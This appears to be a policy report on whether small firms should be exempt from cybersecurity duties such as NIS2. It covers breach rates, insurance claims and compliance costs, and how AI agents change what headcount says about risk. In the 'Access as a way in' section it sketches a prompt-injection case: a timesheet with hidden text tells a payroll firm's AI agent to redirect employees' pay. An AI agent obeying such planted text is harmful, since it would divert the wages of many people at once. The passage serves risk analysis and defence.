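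The first row is the least informative because it includes fraudulent emails that nobody answered. About half of the British businesses that reported a breach or attack had seen only phishing, meaning fraudulent emails or websites. Yet 31% of large firms reported no breach or attack, although one large firm told interviewers that it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. The answers evidently depend on what the interviewee knew and remembered.

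The second row counts phishing only if someone fell for it or the sender had targeted the firm specifically. The rates for other kinds of cyber crime, such as hacking or ransomware, are much lower, at 3% of all businesses and 6% of large ones.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns that small firms may report fewer attacks because they are worse at spotting them. For that to explain the whole gap in cyber crime, about two-thirds of victims with under 10 staff would have to be unaware of the crime. That is possible for phishing, since an employee may click a bad link and never mention it. It is much less plausible for the Dutch figures, which count only attacks with consequences, such as computer systems that stopped working. A five-person firm would notice such a failure, yet the Dutch gap is wider than the British one.

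Small firms probably suffer fewer serious incidents per firm, although their defences are weaker. In the Netherlands, 86% of firms with at least 250 staff had taken ten or more of the 12 precautions in the survey, compared with 13% of firms with fewer than 10 staff. Large firms probably have more incidents because they have more accounts, computers and people who can make mistakes, which outweighs their better protection.

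Per employee, the comparison reverses, and small firms have the higher risk. If a five-person firm had the Dutch rate of 3% and every extra employee brought the same risk, a firm with 250 staff would have about a 78% chance of an incident each year. The actual figure for firms of that size and above is 16%. This supports the law professor Pierce's argument that small firms cause more than their share of harm, but only if an incident at a tiny firm does nearly as much damage as one at a large firm.

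The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025) compared American firms' security scores with their revenue and found that, in most industries, preparedness was lowest among mid-sized firms and higher among small and large ones. The dip was especially large in finance. Mid-sized firms may be large enough to attract criminals but too small to have a proper security team.

### Insurance claims by size

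Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate a rate. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the number of claims per 100 policies:

| Claims per 100 policies | Small firms, 2024 | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2024 | Large firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and UK | 0.85 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.75 |
| United States | 1.21 | 1.39 | 15.16 | 9.95 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.28 | 0.29 | 12.98 | 14.22 |

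In 2025, large firms filed insurance claims 1.1 times as often as small ones in Europe, seven times as often in the United States and 49 times as often in Australia and New Zealand. Criminals can attack from anywhere, so their preferences probably don't differ that much between regions. Chubb attributes much of the American gap to lawsuits over data and privacy violations, which are rare in Europe. Claims rates therefore depend partly on how often people sue.

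It also leaves out losses within the policyholder's deductible and firms with no insurance. Only 19% of Dutch firms had cyber insurance in 2025, and insurers may turn away the worst-protected applicants, so the true rate for small firms could be higher. The size bands are uncertain too. Chubb's report defines small European firms as those with revenue of up to $10 million, while Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report*, a web summary of the same kind of data, puts the limit at $99 million. The payroll firm and the IT company are small under both definitions.

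Another insurer, Coalition, had a similar overall claims rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries.

### What a breach costs firms of different sizes

A breach costs a large firm more money but usually takes a smaller share of its revenue. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analysed American insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, about 38,000 of which had recorded losses. The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue under $25 million, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for larger ones.

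The worst cases differ more. For the small firms, the worst 2.5% of losses exceeded 7% of a year's revenue, and the worst 10% exceeded about 3%. In the two larger groups, the cutoff for the worst 2.5% was no more than 2% of revenue. In dollars, large firms had the bigger losses, with the worst 2.5% starting above $22 million, compared with about $1 million for small firms.

The payroll firm has €3 million of turnover, so 3% is €90,000 and 7% is €210,000. The €60,000 assumed earlier for its own losses is 2% of turnover, which is worse than a typical claim but well short of the extreme. A firm with a thin profit margin could fail after losing 7% of its revenue, which helps explain why an attack can ruin a small business while costing little by national standards.

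These are mostly the insured firm's own losses, but the case against exemptions is about harm to everyone else. Claims by outsiders, such as lawsuits, appeared in only 6.4% of cases in Verizon's study, with a median of about $22,000. The true share is probably higher, since lawsuits take years and many recent claims are still open. But an employee who goes unpaid for a week and doesn't sue isn't in the data, so we can't use the study to judge whether €300,000 is a reasonable guess at what a breach of the payroll firm would cost other people.

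Large claims come disproportionately from large firms. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of claims by companies with revenue of at least $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of claims by smaller companies. Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs* reports on a study by the accounting firm RSM that also divides companies at $2 billion. By the figures in its title, the average large-company claim costs about 51 times as much as the average claim by a smaller company. In NetDiligence's data, the large companies had about 116 times the revenue of the smaller ones. If the two studies describe similar firms, the average claim takes more than twice as large a share of a smaller company's revenue, although "smaller" here includes firms with $1 billion in sales.

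Most attacks cost far less than these claims suggest. In the British survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive breach or attack was £0 for businesses with under 50 staff and £30 for larger ones. Where an attack had an outcome such as lost files or stolen money, the medians were £560 and £570. The most expensive tenth of cases differed much more, starting at £10,000 for the smaller businesses and £83,600 for the larger ones.

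The Cyentia Institute, by contrast, puts the median loss at almost $3 million. It uses incidents made public through lawsuits, company filings and breach notices, which rarely include a firm that loses £560. The medians of £0, $83,000 (for all firms in Verizon's claims study) and $3 million may each be correct for the cases they cover. Multiplying the British survey's 42% attack rate by Cyentia's $3 million would give an absurd average loss of over $1 million a year for tiny firms, because the two figures cover different kinds of incidents.

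### How well small firms stop ransomware

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits if firms worry about ransomware. However, an outside research company carried out the interviews, between January and March 2026. The smallest firms in the survey had 100 staff, far more than the payroll firm or the IT company had.

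Among victims with 100 to 250 staff, 34% stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 staff. The shares for the three groups in between were 43%, 42% and 40%. The smallest group lagged behind the others, but the evidence for a steady improvement with size is weak.

Lack of staff is only part of the reason. Among the smallest victims, 43% said having too few security experts on watch had contributed to the attack, as did 40% of the largest. Larger firms were more likely to have data stolen as well as encrypted (20%, compared with 15% or 16% in the other groups), perhaps because they hold more data worth stealing.

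Criminals demand more money from larger organisations, but less relative to revenue. The median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. That is at least 0.28% of yearly revenue for the smaller group and at most 0.11% for the larger. A gang can still earn far more from a large firm, which fits the earlier argument that a gang with time for only 50 extortions a year would choose the biggest victims it could break into.

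The Sophos survey is a poor guide to how common ransomware is. Sophos asked 5,000 organisations whether ransomware had hit them, and if all 2,158 victims came from that group, the rate was 43%. In the British survey, only 7% of businesses with 250 or more staff reported even an attempted ransomware attack.

### Breaches that arrive through a supplier

Verizon found that third parties, such as service or software suppliers, played a part in 48% of breaches, a share 60% higher than the year before. The share was 55% for small firms and 68% in retail. Only 23% of these suppliers fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and it took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions to be fixed.

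These figures only loosely support the worry about firms like the IT company, because Verizon does not report the supplier's size. The third party could be a 40-person firm with passwords to 150 clients or a software giant with 100,000 staff, and only the first would be exempt from NIS2 because of its size. Testing whether exempting small suppliers endangers their clients would require breach records that include the supplier's headcount as well as the victim's.

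When criminals compromised a hosting or service provider, the median loss for each affected customer that claimed was about $141,000 in Verizon's study, compared with $83,000 for all claims, and the worst 2.5% of losses exceeded $12 million. If a break-in at the IT company cost 21 of its 150 clients $141,000 each, their losses would total about $3 million, close to the €3 million assumed earlier. If it cost 50 clients that much, the total would be about $7 million.

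### What these rates do to the earlier examples

The assumed one-in-ten chance of a breach now looks too high for a typical small firm. Chubb's small European customers made 1.6 claims per 100 policies. Among Dutch firms with 10 to 49 staff, 6% had an incident and 1% had one that cost them money. About 3% of British businesses suffered a cyber crime other than phishing.

The €63,600 rule breaks even at the payroll firm only if the firm's yearly chance of a breach is about 35%, as calculated earlier. That is three and a half times the assumed 10%, but nearly twelve times a starting chance of 3%. The case for exempting the firm from a rule this expensive is therefore stronger than the earlier figures suggested.

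The case for regulating the IT company is less clear. The rule costs it €72,000 a year, and a breach does €3.1 million in total damage, so the rule breaks even when the yearly chance of a breach is about 4.6%. At 10%, regulation is clearly worthwhile. At 3%, it would prevent only €46,500 of harm a year.

The IT company's risk may be above average. In the Netherlands, 7% of information and communication firms had an incident in 2024, compared with 4% of all firms. If a breach also cost its clients €7 million instead of €3 million, the break-even chance would fall to about 2%. Whether to regulate the IT company depends on how often criminals break into firms of its kind and how many clients suffer when they do, but nobody has measured either.

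### Whether the gap has narrowed since AI-enabled attacks spread

If AI makes small firms worth attacking, their attack rate should rise faster than large firms' rate. The gap between small and large firms in recorded incidents was already shrinking long before criminals had useful AI. Cyentia Institute compared the number of publicly known incidents in each revenue band with the number of firms in it. A multiple of 1 means a band has as many incidents as expected from its number of firms.

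| Yearly revenue | 2009 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 17 | 7.2 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 110 | 32 |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 530 | 77 |
| More than $100 billion | 3,600 | 620 |

In 2009, a company in the top size band was about 15,000 times as likely to appear in the records as one in the bottom band. By 2024, it was about 1,200 times as likely. The gap also narrowed in Cyentia's estimates of the yearly chance of an incident, which more than doubled for smaller firms and fell for the very largest. The report gives that fall as 50% in its summary but a third in its main text.

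Cyentia can only guess at the causes. Criminals may have turned to easier victims, small firms may have put more of their business online than they could protect, and regulation may have forced large companies to improve their security. Breach notification laws may also have brought more small firms into the public record, even if criminals attacked them no more often than before. Further narrowing of the gap after 2025 would therefore not by itself be evidence of an AI effect.

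In official Dutch surveys, however, incidents have become much rarer at firms of every size since 2016, and the ratio of the largest firms' incident rate to the smallest firms' rose slightly, from about four to five. In Britain, the share of large firms suffering a cyber crime other than phishing fell from 16% in the 2023/2024 official survey to 6% in the latest one, while the share of all businesses stayed at 3%. The gap narrowed because large firms did better. The latest figure for large firms is based on only 155 of them, so 6% is about nine firms.

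Chubb's European figures come closest to the pattern that AI would be expected to produce. Claims by small firms rose 86% in a single year while claims by large ones fell, which almost closed the gap. Chubb suggests that criminals are increasingly targeting small firms. But the new rate of 1.58 is the same as the rate Chubb recorded in 2020, well before criminals had capable AI agents. Chubb also saw only a small rise in the United States and almost none in Australia and New Zealand. One year of claims from one insurer in one region is too little to establish a trend, but the next figures are worth watching.

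Almost all these data end too early to show much about attacks run by AI. Verizon's breach records stop in October 2025, and the British interviews ended that December. The first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack and the first reported ransomware attack run by an AI agent both came in 2026.

The next British survey should be the best test. If it keeps to its usual timetable, interviewers will speak to firms in the second half of 2026 and the results will appear in spring 2027. The Dutch monitor will take longer, since its 2024 figures came from the 2025 edition. Chubb and Coalition should also publish their 2026 claims data in spring. Verizon's next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, but it will again give shares of victims, so readers will need a count of firms by size to calculate rates.

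Even the British survey can detect only large changes. About 1% of its 1,154 businesses with under 10 staff, or roughly 12 firms, reported ransomware. If the true rate doubled to 2%, about 23 would report it, a difference that could almost be due to chance. A rise to 3.5%, or about 40 firms, would be clear. The sample has only 155 large firms, so if their ransomware rate halved from 7%, the drop could not be distinguished from chance. A change in the gap between small and large firms will therefore be easiest to see if it comes from a change in the small firms' rate.

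## Whether security duties make small firms safer, and at what cost

The calculations so far rest on a guess that a security rule halves the harm a firm can expect from breaches. If the rule prevented only a tenth of that harm, the IT company's yearly chance of a breach would have to be about 23%, instead of 4.6%, for the rule to pay for itself. The case for extending duties to small firms therefore depends on how much harm the duties prevent. The best evidence comes from a voluntary British scheme and from American laws that make firms tell people about breaches, and neither is much like NIS2.

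### Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks over the internet. To get a certificate, a firm must have firewalls, secure settings on its devices, limits on who can use which account, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. The firm answers a questionnaire, its board signs off the answers, and an outside assessor reviews them. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year.

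The five controls block most of the flaws they target, according to two technical studies described in Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). A 2015 study found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study of 137 flaws, each affecting at least one of 20 SMEs, found that the controls dealt fully with 69% and partly with another 29%. These results apply to a firm that keeps the controls working all year, and they don't cover attacks such as a phone call that tricks an employee into paying a false invoice.

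Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. Confidence was lowest among those with fewer than 10 staff, at 74%. But the evaluators did not count attacks, partly because an organisation may go years without one and may not want to discuss those it has had. They also could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones.

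Matching matters because careful firms are more likely to join. The evaluators asked certificate holders how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, those answers imply that the certificate adds little. The evaluators suspect that firms overrate their own good habits, and one interview supports this. A large business said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 computers that were at the end of their supported life and that nobody had been monitoring.

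### Fewer insurance claims

Supporters of the scheme mostly cite insurance figures. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. That figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites older data from 2022, when certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy.

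Comparing firms with the same policy ensures that both groups can claim for the same things, but it doesn't remove the effect of careful firms choosing to get certified. Suppose the certified firms would have made 60% fewer claims than the others even without the certificate. If the certificate halved their remaining claims, the gap would be 80%. The insurer's figures would show the same gap if the certificate had no effect and those firms would have made 80% fewer claims anyway.

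The NCSC describes a firm that required certification across a large supply chain and then saw around 80% fewer security incidents. Because certification was compulsory, the result does not depend on careful suppliers volunteering. But the case has no comparison group, so incidents might have fallen for other reasons, especially if the firm acted after an unusually bad year.

A cheap duty could be justified even if the controls prevent much less harm than the 80% gap suggests. At a 3% yearly chance of a breach, the payroll firm's expected harm is €10,800 a year, including losses to the 5,000 people it pays. If three-quarters of the gap exists because careful firms are more likely to join, the controls themselves prevent 20% of the harm. They would then be worth €2,160 a year, which might just cover a few hundred pounds for the certificate and some staff time. Only €360 of that benefit would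 go to the firm, so it would probably not pay for the controls unless required to.

Few small firms pay for certification. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In Pye Tait Consulting's 2023 breakdown by size, 0.2% of private businesses with fewer than 10 staff had one, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49, 12.6% of those with 50 to 249 and 30.8% of larger ones. The most common main reason for joining, given by 35%, was that a government contract required it. Requiring certification therefore gets firms to certify, whether or not it makes them safer.

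### Laws that make firms disclose breaches

Every American state passed a breach-notification law between 2003 and 2018. These laws require a firm to warn people after losing their data, but do not tell it how to protect that data. They are meant to prompt victims to protect themselves and firms to invest in security to avoid embarrassment. Because states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

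*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used federal complaint data from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) covered a longer period, 2005 to 2019, and also found a drop in identity theft in the early years, but the drop disappeared over the full period. It found no detectable effect of the laws on the number of breaches or on how many records each breach exposed.

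That second result may understate the laws' effect. Notification laws cause more breaches to be reported, so the recorded number could stay level while the true number fell. The laws also usually apply according to where the victims live, not where the firm is. From 2003, a retailer in a state with no law had to obey California's if it had Californian customers, which makes it harder to compare states with and without laws. Other researchers followed individual firms through the same changes and did find fewer breaches. They also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise.

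The details of breach notification laws seem to matter a good deal. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of each provision separately using synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that followed the same trend before the law changed.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | about −10% |
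| Duty to notify also covers encrypted data | about −10% |
| Basic duty to notify victims | −3% to −5% |
| Victims can sue | −3% to −5% |
| Firms must disclose even low-risk breaches | about +5% |

The increase in the last row is odd. People may ignore warnings when they get too many, or more warnings may lead more people to file a report. Either way, a law can add to a firm's paperwork and make the measured outcome worse.

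A small effect can still be worthwhile when the duty is cheap. If notification cut the payroll firm's expected harm by 10%, it would save €1,080 a year. Writing to 5,000 people might cost €10,000, but with a 3% chance of a breach each year, the average cost is €300 a year. A bigger problem is that we cannot tell from state totals for identity theft whether small or large firms caused the improvement.

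Fear of losing customers may also be a weak incentive to improve security. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied the 2014 breach at the American retailer Home Depot, in which criminals used a supplier's stolen login to steal 56 million card numbers. They compared sales at 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close, over the 20 weeks around the disclosure. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen most at the stores near a Lowe's, but they did not.

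The estimates are imprecise, though. The margin of error for sales was roughly plus or minus 18%, and the data on store visits are consistent with anything from a 5% fall to a 7% rise. The study therefore rules out a mass loss of customers, but not the loss of a few in every hundred. The incentive is probably weaker still at the payroll firm, since the people whose bank details it holds are not its customers and cannot switch to another provider.

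### What covered firms spend

NIS2 is too new for a before-and-after study of the firms it newly covers, so the evidence is mostly self-reported. Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) surveyed 1,080 organisations for ENISA in *NIS Investments 2025*. Of these, 70% said their main reason for spending on security was to comply with laws such as NIS2. When asked what the spending had achieved, 45% named better compliance, 41% better risk management and 35% faster or more accurate detection of incidents.

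Those answers suggest that legal duties lead to more than paperwork, but 28% of the surveyed organisations still took more than three months to fix critical flaws, and 30% had not assessed their security in the past year. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* found that organisations in sectors new to NIS2 were already spending about as much on security as those the 2016 directive covered. This suggests that the older directive did not raise spending sharply, unless the new sectors had begun to prepare or had always needed to spend more.

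The survey is a poor guide to what security duties would cost a small firm, because only 17% of respondents were SMEs and the median organisation spent €1.5 million a year on security, half the payroll firm's turnover. Security took 9% of IT budgets. If the payroll firm spent €150,000 a year on IT, 9% would be €13,500. The rule in the earlier example would cost €63,600, nearly five times as much.

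Official estimates have a similar weakness. When the Commission proposed NIS2 in 2020, it expected newly covered firms to raise their security spending by at most 22% in the first years, and firms under the old directive by 12%. The board that reviews the Commission's assessments had asked for a stronger analysis of the cost to medium-sized firms. A percentage increase makes sense for a firm that already has a security team to expand. If the payroll firm spends €10,000, a 22% increase is €2,200, which would not pay for the yearly test, let alone someone on call. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2023) put the cost of NIS2 to German businesses at €7.3 billion, but we can't tell from a national total what a firm with 60 staff would pay.

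Small firms are limited by a shortage of security staff as well as by money. Philippou and colleagues found that 94% of SMEs had difficulty attracting security staff, compared with 83% of large firms, and they cite an estimate that the EU was short of 299,000 security specialists in 2024. If a lower threshold brought in 100,000 small firms and each needed a quarter of a specialist's time, the shortage would grow by 25,000 people, or about 8%. Some of those firms would compete with hospitals for the same recruits.

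### Firms that stay just below the line

Some firms stay small to remain exempt, which Bradford counted among the costs of exemptions. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 staff. Using data from 1995 to 2007, they found far more firms just under 50 staff than the overall pattern of firm sizes would predict. They estimated that the laws worked like a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, mostly because French wages did not fall to absorb the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

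Those figures cover many labour laws together, so a single security directive should do far less damage. But the incentive to stay below the 50-employee threshold can be strong. In the running example, the rule costs a firm with 50 staff €75,000 a year and a firm with 49 nothing. If an employee costs €40,000 a year, hiring the fiftieth would cost €115,000 a year. The rule costs 3.75% of the wage bill at 50 staff and 1.35% at 250, so a firm that expects to grow quickly would ignore the threshold, while one that expects to stay near 50 would think hard about crossing it.

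A firm that stops hiring at 49 staff to avoid NIS2 also leaves its customers without the protection the directive was meant to give them. Lowering the threshold to 10 staff would mostly move the problem to firms with nine. It would help more to phase duties in, for example by requiring a few basic controls of every firm and adding others gradually as firms grow, so that no single hire adds €75,000 in compliance costs.

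### Whether AI makes defence and compliance cheaper

If AI did much of the compliance work, the fixed cost would fall and the case for exemptions would weaken. How far the cost would fall depends on which parts of the work AI can do. The table splits the €60,000 from the earlier example into invented amounts and assumes that AI does most of the reading, writing and routine testing.

| Yearly fixed cost | Without AI | With AI |
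|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and following changes | €8,000 | €2,000 |
| Written policies | €12,000 | €2,000 |
| Yearly test | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| Person on call for incidents | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| Total | €60,000 | €29,000 |

This lowers the break-even size in Bradford's formula from 50 staff to about 24, which is still larger than the payroll firm. The rule would now cost the firm €32,600 a year, which is worthwhile only if its yearly chance of a breach is at least about 18%. The measured rate for firms of its kind is about 3%. Most of the cost is for a person on call, because a firm needs somebody who can decide at night whether to shut down its systems.

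Small firms could share a security specialist. If the specialist costs €100,000 a year and looks after 20 firms, each pays €5,000. If AI sorted the alerts so that the specialist could look after 100 firms, each would pay €1,000. The likely seller of such a service is a company like the 40-person IT company, which would then have access to even more clients' systems and become an even more attractive target. That would strengthen the case for regulating it.

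AI also adds to the work. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) warns that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to help fix them, which favours attackers. Suppose the IT company installs three urgent updates a month for each of its 150 clients, at half an hour each. That takes 225 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs. If AI doubles the number of flaws that need urgent fixes, the work takes three people. If AI also cuts the time per update to ten minutes, it takes one. The Commission does not think the tools for faster repairs are ready, and plans a competition to develop a system that helps security teams with repairs from start to finish.

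Access to the strongest tools is uneven too. The Commission complains that some AI developers restrict their most capable models to selected organisations without explaining how they choose them. It planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on who in Europe should get access, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. A 12-person payroll firm is none of these, so it would benefit only through a security company that serves it. The Commission also planned a platform for testing AI defences, but participants would use their own access to AI models and pay their own costs, which suits the hospital group much better than the payroll firm.

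The Commission urges organisations to start using freely downloadable AI models now to look for weaknesses. Someone still has to run the model, judge which findings are real and make the repairs, so a slow or badly staffed firm gains little from a longer list of problems. Small firms may gain more from work that others do for them. The Commission wants sponsors to lend skilled people and AI tools to the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software, which is part of nearly every program. Each fix would protect every firm that installed it.

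### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could learn most about NIS2 by comparing firms just above and just below 50 staff in the same sectors. A food producer with 52 staff and one with 48 face similar criminals and have similar budgets, but only the larger one must comply. If breach rates drop suddenly at 50 staff, the directive is the most likely cause.

The researchers would first have to check whether unusually many firms have 49 staff. If so, some of them chose that size to escape the rule, and they may care less about security than firms above the threshold. Leaving out the firms closest to 50 would reduce this problem. The researchers would also need the firms' accounts, since a firm with fewer than 50 staff is still covered if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million.

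Official incident reports would be useless for this comparison because only covered firms have to file them, so firms above the line would appear to suffer more incidents even if the directive worked perfectly. The researchers would need a source that covers both groups equally, such as a random survey like the Dutch one, insurance claims, or scans that count unrepaired devices visible from the internet. Flaws are much more common than breaches, so a difference would show up sooner in scans.

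The study would need many firms because breaches are rare. If 6% of firms below the line have an incident each year, as in the Dutch figures for firms with 10 to 49 staff, detecting a fall to 3% would take about 750 firms on each side. Detecting a fall of a tenth, to 5.4%, would take about 23,000 on each side, and the best effects in Kesari's data are that size. Few countries have that many firms close to the line in the sectors NIS2 covers, so several national agencies would have to ask the same questions.

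Countries adopted NIS2 late and at different times, so researchers could check whether incidents among firms with 50 to 60 staff fell in each country when its law began. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, and some other countries took longer. Researchers could test the reverse in Hungary, which in January 2026 exempted some firms that had counted as large only through their parent companies. If those firms now neglect their security, the decline should be visible in scans within a year or two.

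A comparison at 50 staff measures the effect on firms of about that size, but the payroll firm has 12. For firms that small, a lottery would work better. A government could invite small firms to apply for free Cyber Essentials certification and help with the five controls, give places to a random half of the applicants, and track both halves' claims through the same insurer for a few years. Careful firms would be equally common in both halves, so any difference in claims would come from the help and the controls.

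## Whether headcount still measures risk when firms use AI agents

Comparing firms with 48 and 52 staff makes sense only if attackers who broke into either could do similar damage. AI agents could make this less likely, because a firm that uses them well can take on many more clients without hiring anyone. EU rules do not count software as staff, so an agent that does the work of ten clerks adds nothing to a firm's headcount.

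### What headcount stands in for

Legislators use headcount and turnover as rough guides to how much data a firm holds, how many people depend on it and how much it can spend on security. All three used to grow with staff because people did the work. A clerk can check only so many payslips a month, so a payroll bureau that wanted to handle twice as many had to hire roughly twice as many clerks.

Suppose the 12-person payroll firm serves 50 clients with 5,000 employees in total, or about 417 per staff member. It then uses agents to collect timesheets, calculate pay, prepare payments and answer routine questions, while its staff handle unusual cases. If that let the firm serve 400 clients with 40,000 employees, it would be doing work that used to need 96 staff.

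The same growth at the 40-person IT company would have legal consequences. It has 150 clients, or 3.75 per member of staff. At that rate, it would reach 50 staff and come under NIS2 at about 188 clients. It would need 107 people to serve 400. If agents let its current 40 staff serve 400 clients, it stays exempt, whereas such a company used to cross the size threshold automatically as it grew.

### Access as a way in

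An agent that runs payroll has to read clients' mail, open their staff records and send payments to a bank. Firms often grant this access through tokens, digital keys that let one program act inside another without a password each time. Anyone who steals a token can do whatever its owner allowed the agent to do.

Without first stealing anything, a criminal could email a payroll firm a timesheet with hidden text that tells the firm's AI agent to change the bank account an employee is paid into. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so the agent might obey. A clerk can also be fooled by a false email, but changes one account at a time and may phone the client to check. An agent connected to 400 clients could make the change hundreds of times before anyone looked.

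Criminals also disguise harmful software as AI tools. Kaspersky's *Inside the 2026 SMB threat landscape* (2026) counts 33,352 attacks on smaller businesses between January and April 2026 in which harmful or unwanted software posed as one of five popular AI services. That was almost five times as many as a year earlier, though fake messaging and video-call apps were 12 times as common. Kaspersky sells security software and counts what its products detected, so the figures reflect attempted attacks more than successful ones.

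### Security work without security staff

Agents can also do security work that a small firm doesn't have the staff to do. Suppose the payroll firm's systems produce 40 warnings a day and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take nearly seven hours a day, which a 12-person firm is unlikely to do. If an agent correctly dismissed 36 of them, someone could check the other four in 40 minutes.

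Small firms don't seem to use AI this way very often. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK department DSIT, draws on interviews with 3,500 businesses in spring 2025. Among those using AI or planning to, 18% had security in mind as one of the uses, compared with 31% of large businesses. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) surveyed 2,018 SMEs in 12 countries and found that 46% had minimal security measures or none. The survey reached firms through online platforms such as Amazon, so the sample is not representative, and firms that sell nothing online may be worse protected.

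An agent that does security work needs wide access to the firm's systems. If an attacker takes control of it, the firm loses the agent's protection and the attacker gains that access.

### Which firms use AI

Official surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses any AI, so a firm can count as a user if one employee edits a letter with a chatbot. The US figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the British figures from the Office for National Statistics, and the Irish figures from the Central Statistics Office. The EU figures are Eurostat's, as quoted in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026).

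| Share of firms using any AI | Under 10 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | not surveyed | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| Ireland, 2025 | not surveyed | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% |
| US, to May 2026 | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | – | 32% (100–249 staff) | 37% |
| UK, June 2026 | 28% | – | – | 49% |

The questions differ between countries, so the rows are hard to compare. Within each row, AI use rises with firm size. Among EU firms with at least ten staff, 20.0% used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the European Data Portal.

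The American survey's figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Census Bureau then stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function. Only about 10% of the businesses it contacted answered the detailed questions on AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and those that answered may not be typical.

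Small firms trailed large ones in AI use by 23 percentage points in 2023 and by 35 in 2025, according to official statistics cited by Bianchini and colleagues. In the United States, use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 staff but did not change significantly among smaller ones. If agents are turning small firms into large operations, this is happening at a minority of them.

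That minority may use AI more heavily than large firms do. Among British businesses that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than 10 staff told the ONS that they use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Based on the shares in the table, about 4.8% of all the smallest businesses and 4.4% of all the largest use AI extensively, which is nearly the same. Large businesses were more often unsure how much they used AI, so their figure may be too low.

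### Which firms use agents

In DSIT's survey, 7% of the businesses that used AI had an agent, which is about 1% of all businesses. The sample contained only 59 agent users, too few to compare by firm size. Most people DSIT interviewed at length had not heard of agentic AI, but those interviews ended in May 2025, and agents have since become much more capable.

In the Irish survey, 6.2% of enterprises used AI to automate workflows or help with decisions in 2025. That category comes close to agents, though it would include much simpler software. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 61% of SMEs used AI, but about three-quarters of those used only simple ready-made tools for isolated tasks.

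Trade figures are higher. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that about 20% of surveyed organisations used coding agents on a large scale, compared with 31% of larger enterprises. Nearly 90% of respondents regularly used AI in some part of the business, about four times the official American rate, so they can't be typical firms. But even among these respondents, larger organisations were more likely to use coding agents on a large scale.

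There is little sign yet that firms are doing the same work with fewer people. In a British Chambers of Commerce survey reported by IT Brief UK, 95% of British SMEs that use AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce in the past year. American data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put the share of firms with AI-related job cuts at 2%.

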